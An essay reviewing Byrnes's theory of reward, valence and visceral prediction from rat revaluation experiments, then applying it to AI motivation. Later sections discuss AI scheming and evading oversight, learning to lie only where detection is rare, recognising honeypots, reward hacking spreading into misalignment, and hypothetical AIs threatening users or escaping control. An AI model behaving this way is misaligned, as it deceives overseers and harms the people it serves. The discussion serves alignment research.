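Byrnes uses the first route to explain why the rats that had drunk sugar-water while thirsty pressed the lever. The valence predictor takes feelings of thirst as one of its inputs, and these rats had learned that thirst together with sugar-water is good. When the lever later brought sugar-water to mind, the predicted valence was high, and the Steering Subsystem accepted that prediction. The other rats had never experienced the combination. Their Steering Subsystem contained an innate rule that makes such a drink rewarding during thirst, and their cortex held the knowledge that the lever brings sugar-water, but no visceral prediction strong enough to connect the two arose at the lever.

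In Byrnes's account of the salt experiment, the lever evoked a strong prediction of salt both before and after the injection, and only the innate response to that prediction changed.

A simple illustration shows the difference. Suppose that each squirt delivers one unit of salt, that a unit is worth −1 to a rat with enough salt, and that the learning rate is 0.5. Over three trials the predicted valence of the lever goes from 0 to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875. The separate prediction of salt rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. An innate rule now multiplies the salt prediction by the current worth of salt:

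- with enough salt: −1 × 0.875 = −0.875
- short of salt: +1 × 0.875 = +0.875

The lever becomes attractive without a new trial if the Steering Subsystem uses this result to override the stored valence of −0.875. A rat with only the stored valence would have to taste the salt again, and one taste would raise the valence only to about +0.06. These numbers are invented, and Byrnes does not give his rule in this form, but *Neural Networks With Motivation* uses the same change of sign, multiplying the amount of salt by a motivation that is −1 normally and +1 on a low-sodium diet.

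Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, turned a similar idea into a full learning model. Their simulated animal learns a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food, water or salt, using the ordinary temporal-difference rule. It then adds these values together, each weighted by the current need:

V(x) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(x)

Here x is the situation, Vᵢ is the expected amount of reward of kind i, and mᵢ is the animal's present need for it. In their simulation, changing the weight for salt made the salt lever attractive at once, while a standard temporal-difference learner kept avoiding it. The result shows that the mechanism can work, but it does not establish that rats use it, because the modellers assumed from the start that the animal tracks salt separately.

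The two routes do not explain why thirsty rats had no useful visceral prediction at the lever. Byrnes proposes that visceral predictions fade much faster than valence predictions as an outcome becomes more distant. He gives the example of someone whose crush has agreed to go on a date with them once they find a proper job. Two months later, the hope of romance still motivates them to spell-check a cover letter, but their heart does not race as they do it.

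Discount factors can illustrate the size of the effect. If valence keeps 90% of its strength at each step away from the outcome and a visceral prediction keeps 30%, then after five steps 59% of the valence remains but only about 0.2% of the visceral prediction. Byrnes doubts that the brain discounts in the way RL algorithms do, so this too is only an illustration. The model of Millidge and colleagues uses one discount factor for all kinds of reward, but they note that separate factors would be easy to add.

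### Whether to call the salt result model-based

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, classify the salt result differently, as model-based Pavlovian learning. Computational work had mostly presumed that Pavlovian learning was model-free, but Dayan and Berridge argue that the rats must have predicted what the outcome was as well as how good it had been. This is supported by a variation on blocking in which the experimenter adds the light and also switches the food to another kind of equal value. The animal does learn about the light, so it must have been predicting more than value.

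Predicting saltiness is not enough to make the lever attractive, because a planner that searched its memories of salt would find only disgusting ones. Dayan and Berridge acknowledged that nobody had proposed a complete algorithm for computing the new value of the predicted taste. Byrnes's innate rule is a candidate for this step.

Byrnes objects that the label "model-based" covers two different things, planning with a world model that the cortex has learned and an innate rule in the Steering Subsystem. The cortex can predict that a jump in the lake will ruin a phone, whereas the salt rule converts one signal into another without predicting anything. He also objects that the label separates habits from plans, which he regards as the same kind of thing. The idea of biting one's nails now and the idea of going out to buy candy are both states of the cortex's world model, so in his view all voluntary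 behaviour is model-based.

The objection about innate rules is the stronger of the two, and Dayan and Berridge themselves cite some of the best evidence for it. In 1982, Wirsig and Grill found that rats without a neocortex could still revalue what they had learned about salt once they were short of it. Assigning value to a taste therefore doesn't require cortical planning. The finding is also a slight problem for Byrnes, because in his theory the cortex produces the thoughts that the Thought Assessors score. He can reply that the Thought Assessors may use signals from anywhere in the brain.

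Dayan and Berridge are also less committed to elaborate planning than the label "model-based" suggests. In the simplest mechanism they consider, which comes from Pavlov, the cue activates some of the brain's sensory response to the outcome and so takes on some of its appeal. Much of this dispute is about what "model-based" means. Dayan and Berridge apply the term to any mechanism that predicts the identity of an outcome, so it covers Byrnes's salt predictor. Millidge and colleagues call their own very similar mechanism model-free because it learns how much salt to expect in total without learning which event follows which.

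The objection about habits is weaker, because Byrnes explains that with enough repetition, pressing a lever can acquire positive valence of its own, without any thought of the food. He accepts the behavioural difference that "model-free" was meant to describe and rejects only the term.

A substantive disagreement remains about why thirsty rats need to taste sugar-water before their behaviour changes. Dayan and Berridge discuss a proposal by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues that the planning system has an estimate of the drink's new value, but the estimate is uncertain because the bodily state is new. Under this proposal, habit controls behaviour because its estimate is more certain, until the rat tastes the drink and the planning system's uncertainty falls. In Byrnes's account, information about the new value never reaches the circuit that would use it.

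### How well the evidence supports the theory

The theory's most useful prediction concerns distance from the outcome, and some Pavlovian results agree with it. Dayan and Berridge report that the effect of cues paired directly with food changes as soon as the food loses its value, while the effect of cues learned only through other cues changes less. Salt experiments with no delay also fit the prediction. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had drunk a bitter or sour liquid mixed with salt. When they later became short of salt for the first time, they sought out that liquid even without salt in it. These results don't rule out Daw's proposal, since an animal may also be more certain about outcomes that are close.

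In January 2026 Byrnes conceded that he had oversimplified the point about distance. He had relied on Dickinson's morning walk towards the watermelon, when Dickinson felt nauseous only when he saw the fruit. Byrnes now says that after Dickinson had gagged on it, the mere idea of eating watermelon would have made his stomach churn, which is a visceral reaction to something distant. Byrnes suggests that the brain has several nausea predictors with different sensitivities, and that one set can train another. He maintains that valence predictions generally reach further than visceral ones.

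The correction makes the theory harder to test. If some visceral predictions reach a long way, distance alone no longer determines which experiments should require incentive learning. Researchers would have to measure each prediction's reach separately. A commenter on the post pointed out that "reach" could mean several things, including how quickly a prediction spreads to earlier events during training, how far it extends after training, and whether a small circuit can recognise a complicated plan at all.

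Byrnes isn't certain that the salt experiment involved visceral predictions. If the rats had already learned the value of salt from slightly salty feed, their valence predictor could have generalised to the much stronger solution, by the same mechanism as in the sugar-water experiment. He considers this less likely but worth checking.

Byrnes admits that even someone who accepts his framework can usually think of several explanations for a revaluation result. He calls such experiments "annoyingly indirect" and prefers to learn from studies that trace connections between neurons, or that stimulate or destroy particular cells. The rat experiments are therefore more useful as illustrations of his theory than as evidence for it.

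Evidence about cell types bears more directly on the two subsystems. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive aggression, and others that drive parenting. Lischinsky and colleagues (2023) studied two groups of amygdala cells with different embryonic origins and found that they became active in very different circumstances and connected to different targets. Byrnes would expect this if the genome wires each visceral predictor to its own innate reaction, though he says he lacks solid evidence either way.

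Dopamine recordings are also suggestive. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey and found that some responded more to juice cues and others more to banana cues. Most responded to a mixture of the two, so the teaching signals were less separate than the simplest version of their model requires.

Such findings show that some circuits have specific innate wiring, but not that the cortex lacks it, which is the other half of Byrnes's claim. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises his division of the brain as part of a "remarkable synthesis", but Byrnes himself lists prominent opponents, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum.

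In the 2020 post, Byrnes imagined how Pinker might explain the salt experiment. The rat would have innate modules for understanding food and taste, planning the route to the lever, and making sense of the room in three dimensions. Byrnes answered that this may be a fair description of an adult brain, but that learning could have produced all of it. He pointed out that the cortex has a similar structure throughout, which suggests a single learning algorithm. He also said that he could not imagine how innate modules would take in learned content or communicate with one another. He admitted that this sounded like a poor reason, and it is, because his failure to imagine a mechanism is weak evidence that evolution didn't find one.

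Newborn animals offer a better test. A reader of the series raised the case of the Virginia opossum, which is born after 11 to 13 days of gestation and climbs into its mother's pouch to find a teat, with very little time to learn how. Byrnes replied that the brainstem and hypothalamus could produce this behaviour on their own, and cited a 1982 report that infant rats suckle normally after surgeons remove their cortex. His reply shows that such behaviour needn't depend on innate knowledge in the cortex, though the cortex may still have some.

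Byrnes believes that his main conclusions would hold even if some cortical circuits had useful settings at birth, because learning would still supply nearly all of the detail. A full innate diet module would be a more serious problem for the theory. If every rat were born with a representation of salty food in the same place in its brain, evolution could connect the salt rule to it directly. The rule would still explain why the lever became attractive, but the rat would no longer need a learned Thought Assessor to signal to the Steering Subsystem that salt was coming.

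## What rewards would make an AI want

Designers of a brain-like AGI could write its reward function, but training would produce its motives. Researchers disagree about whether the AGI would want reward itself.

### Whether a trained AI seeks reward

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that an agent trained with reward usually won't try to get reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press makes the robot more likely to act that way in similar situations, so it becomes good at spotting trash and picking it up. The presses don't create thoughts about the button unless the robot was already acting on such thoughts. When the robot later works out what the button does, it can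 also work out that pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and neglects trash, so if it cares about trash, it has a reason not to press the button.

Theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that some algorithms eventually learn whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Turner argues that these guarantees require the agent to try everything, and that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. He says that if the theorems applied to people, learning would make them travel across the world for cocaine. He also points out that evolution selected animals for reproductive success without making it their goal.

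Turner has since narrowed the argument. He dropped the general claim that reward reinforces whatever computation preceded it, and specified that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust an agent's tendencies to act. He also said he had not analysed RL that starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is important because such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it can think about reward from the start of RL, and RL can then strengthen those thoughts.

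*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a planning agent that learns in the same two ways as the brain does in Byrnes's theory. The agent learns how the world works, and reward separately shapes its desires. It therefore comes to want whatever its world-model credits for past reward, which could be a clean room, the trainer's approval or the reward signal.

Turner and Byrnes agree that an agent can sometimes protect its existing desires. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, much as the robot avoids the button. They disagree about what continued training does. Byrnes expects it to make the agent's desires match the reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes.

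*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats these views as competing predictions within one framework. It calls any computation that influences an AI's actions a cognitive pattern. Training gives more influence to patterns that lead to rewarded actions. To predict which patterns will still have influence once developers deploy the AI, one works out what actions each would cause in training and whether those actions would help it keep its influence.

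A coding agent might be rewarded for the number of tests its program passes, plus a score from a reward model, a network that judges its answers. An agent that wants reward would do very well. So would a schemer, which wants something else in the long run, such as power, and earns reward so that developers will deploy it. An agent with several narrower motives, such as passing tests and scoring well with the reward model, could do equally well. All three could behave identically in training but differently afterwards. An agent that only wants to do what its developers meant would earn less reward wherever a faulty test rewards a wrong answer.

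The basic model assumes that the AI understands the consequences of its actions and that reward alone determines which patterns survive. In practice, developers also test an AI, reject it and train it again. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to find exactly the motives that earn the most reward, partly because an AI may never try some of the possible cheats. If trainers punish a cheat early, the AI may never discover a subtler version that would have been rewarded. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which might be the main influence on them. This omission is serious for a planning agent, since Turner's robot avoids the button by reflecting on its motives.

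*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to ask when reward-seeking would win. On each attempt at a task, the simulated AI either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. The mathematics resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is:

Δp = ηp(1 − p)(A − B)

Suppose the share of attempts that use reward-seeking reasoning, p, is 0.01. The average reward is 0.6 for reward-seeking (A) and 0.5 for the local skill (B), and the learning rate, η, is 1. One step then raises p by only about 0.001. The local skill gets practice on the other 99% of attempts, and it may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common.

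Training on many different tasks can favor reward-seeking, because reasoning about the grader may carry over from one task to the next, while a trick for one task may be useless elsewhere. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to take over.

This result depends on assuming that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The model also assumes that practicing a task directly doesn't improve performance through reward-seeking. That is doubtful, because a programmer can know what a grader wants without knowing how to write the code. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them, so its prediction about varied training is best read as a hypothesis.

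An AI can also be dangerous without wanting reward as such. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant might seize control of its own reward signal, or it might care about the heart rate and steps themselves and force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. Turner's argument, even if correct, rules out only the first possibility.

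### Rewards based on observable behaviour

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an AI's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in use are behaviorist, including those based on human ratings of a chatbot's answers. Byrnes argues that such functions cannot separate "do not lie" from "do not get caught lying", because an overseer can punish only the lies they detect. He expects a brain-like AGI trained this way to scheme, meaning it would pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control.

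The argument works only if the AI breaks rules at least occasionally during training, its overseers miss some of the violations, and the AI can learn which ones they tend to miss. It must also generalise from small evasions to large ones, and be capable enough to plan large ones that it has never tried.

Suppose an AI gains 1 point for an undetected lie, loses 10 for a detected one and gets nothing for honesty. In some situations overseers detect 90% of lies, so lying loses 8.9 points on average. In others they detect 1%, so lying gains 0.89 on average. If both situations are equally common and the AI cannot tell them apart, it learns that lying loses about 4 points on average and stops lying. If it can tell them apart, signs of oversight become a conditioned cue that predicts punishment, and the AI learns to lie only where detection is rare.

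Byrnes argues that training an AI with honeypots, fake opportunities to misbehave that overseers secretly watch, would teach it to recognise traps without removing its interest in real opportunities. He compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. The prisoner still wants to leave, and will go if a riot leaves the gate open and unguarded. Byrnes also rejects the hope that training will favour "follow the rules" because it is simpler than a rule with exceptions, since game-playing systems already learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue.

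In the main reply to Byrnes's post, a commenter argued that rewards normally depend on what an AI did over some limited period, so a secret bid for power would earn reward only if it paid off within that period, which is currently short. He added that overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the AI can't systematically exploit them. The commenter complained that Byrnes assumed a flawless adversary while expecting the AI systems that help the overseers to have weaknesses. He thought Byrnes's argument showed that scheming might happen, but that Byrnes should not have called such reward functions doomed.

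Byrnes answered that a planner can look much further ahead than the time spans over which it has been rewarded, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. He conceded that AI assistants overseeing a comparably capable AI might keep it from drifting too far towards scheming, but he still expects that AI to want to escape if it were sure it could get away with it. He says that a child who enjoys climbing a play structure may sincerely want to go to space, and that it is much easier to stop the child from going than from wanting to.

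The objection about oversight is the stronger one. In the example above, the overseers could miss many lies and still succeed as long as the AI couldn't predict which lies they would miss. Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends on how well the AI can predict this, which will vary with its ability relative to theirs. His argument is good when the AI is far more capable than its overseers, but it doesn't show that every behaviorist reward must fail.

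### Whether to keep updating learned reactions

Byrnes thinks designers would do better with rewards that also depend on what the AI is thinking, and he believes human compassion works this way. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines an all-powerful being offering him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. He will never meet them, and nobody will ever know. He refuses because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant in itself, whereas an AI with a behaviorist reward would lose nothing by pressing the button.

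Byrnes's explanation involves a learned detector for the presence of other people. Faces and voices train it, and it then also responds to thoughts about absent people. He suggests that the detector updates only while someone is physically present, so harming a distant stranger doesn't teach a person that strangers don't matter, even if the harm brings a benefit and no punishment.

This suggested a broader remedy, to stop updating some of an AI's desires before they fit the reward function too closely. Byrnes concluded that designers would face a dilemma. If updating continues, the AI learns to exploit errors in the reward. For example, an AI rewarded for positive human feedback might kidnap people's families to get it. If updating stops, the AI's reactions stay attached to old concepts while its understanding of the world changes. An AI with a frozen desire for "human flourishing" might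 later consider a new technology that fits some of its associations with flourishing and conflicts with others. A person would keep consulting their innate social feelings, but the AI might have nothing comparable.

Stopping early may not preserve a good motive. Byrnes thinks an AI would probably learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people get annoyed when they catch a deception, which gives the AI immediate feedback.

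Phobias are a natural example of reactions that fail to update. Pavlov's dogs salivated less when the metronome no longer brought food, but a fear of spiders can survive thousands of harmless encounters. In Byrnes's account, the learned prediction of fear can trigger the fear itself, which then seems to confirm the prediction. The brain has no innate signal that a garden spider is harmless, and changing the reaction may take carefully designed exposure therapy. Freezing an AI's desires would deliberately produce the same persistence. The AI's case could be worse in one respect, because a concept like flourishing may come to cover quite different things, while a spider remains recognisable.

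A commenter objected that the AI might have moral resources, since language models already reason about unfamiliar moral cases and much human morality comes from culture. The commenter argued that people lived alongside slaves for most of history without apparent concern, so innate compassion alone can't explain modern attitudes. Byrnes doubts that the language models' performance answers his worry, because people have written so much science fiction that many apparently novel cases are already in the models' training data.

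In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes withdrew part of his own argument, writing that he had been wrong to associate limited updating with kindness. On its own, limited updating produces phobias and risk aversion. He refuses to destroy the planet because his reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy. An AI that merely feared detection would be no kinder, and would wait until it had a very good plan. If designers must choose, Byrnes now mostly favours continued updating, which is also normal in humans, although he finds both options intuitively unacceptable.

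### Evidence from language models

Reward hacking means getting reward by cheating, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* found that a language model that learned to do this in training also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. The effect can depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris cite an Anthropic model that pursued such cheats when coding but behaved well in chat.

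*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same spread from cheating to wider misbehaviour. Models' misalignment scores rose as they began to hack, while the scores of models that never learned to hack did not. When the training prompts presented the hack as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, models that hacked scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to.

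This looks like evidence that reward reinforces the model's interpretation of an act as well as the act itself. The model received reward for hacking in both conditions, but hacking was against the rules in one and permitted in the other. The result would fit Byrnes's theory, in which reward reinforces the thought that is active when the reward arrives.

A simpler explanation is that the model learns when to hack. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation prompting as tying the harmful behaviour to cues that are absent from normal use. The behaviour might then persist unnoticed until a similar cue appears, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment in this way.

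Another experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* helps to separate the explanations. Before the RL, researchers trained a model on invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief, maintained it under adversarial prompting and in debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably, but it still developed the wider misalignment. If its general opinion of hacking determined the outcome, the documents should have prevented this. The result favours the explanation based on cues, though a model might also profess a belief without drawing on it while it codes. The evidence therefore supports the limited claim that the context in which a model earns reward affects what it learns, but does not yet establish that the model's interpretation of the act causes the difference.

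*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also provides more direct evidence on whether RL produces reward-seeking. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy used list comprehensions. They included leadership's conflicting preference because a model told only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

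They applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The models sided with the grader more as RL went on, while their preferences among other authorities changed much less. The effect extended to a test of honesty, in which a model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and could then finish its task only by using it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or completed tasks.

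These results count against a confident prediction that RL won't make language models care about reward. They don't show that the models meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because Højmark and colleagues measured how much behaviour follows beliefs about the grader, and a model might satisfy the grader as a means to something else. One of their examples comes close to that definition, though. A model asked for a random odd number answered 4 after seeing stray text indicating that the grader preferred even numbers.

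Byrnes is reluctant to draw conclusions about brain-like AGI from language models. He argued in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that language models get their abilities mostly from pretraining, in which they learn to imitate human text. RL from human ratings then makes fairly small adjustments, because developers deliberately limit how far it can change the model. A brain-like AGI would rely on RL and planning for its abilities and could devise strategies that no human had written down. If he is right, the good behaviour of today's chatbots is weak evidence that the same rewards would be safe for such a system. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give some support to his emphasis on imitation in *The Persona Selection Model*, where they propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

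The case against Byrnes is that RL now does more than slightly adjust models. In the o3 run, it changed whose preferences the model followed, in a specific direction that imitation alone doesn't explain. Byrnes accepted in 2025 that models trained by RL on checkable answers often lied and cheated, and he expected more of this training to weaken the good influence of pretraining. By his reasoning, language models become better evidence about his theory as RL contributes more to their abilities.

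Imitation may still explain part of the reward-hacking results. If Marks and colleagues are right, rewarding a forbidden cheat could strengthen a dishonest character that the model learned from human writing, while rewarding a permitted cheat could strengthen an obedient one. A brain-like AGI that had not first learned to imitate people might have no such characters to strengthen, so permitting the cheat might change its motives much less.
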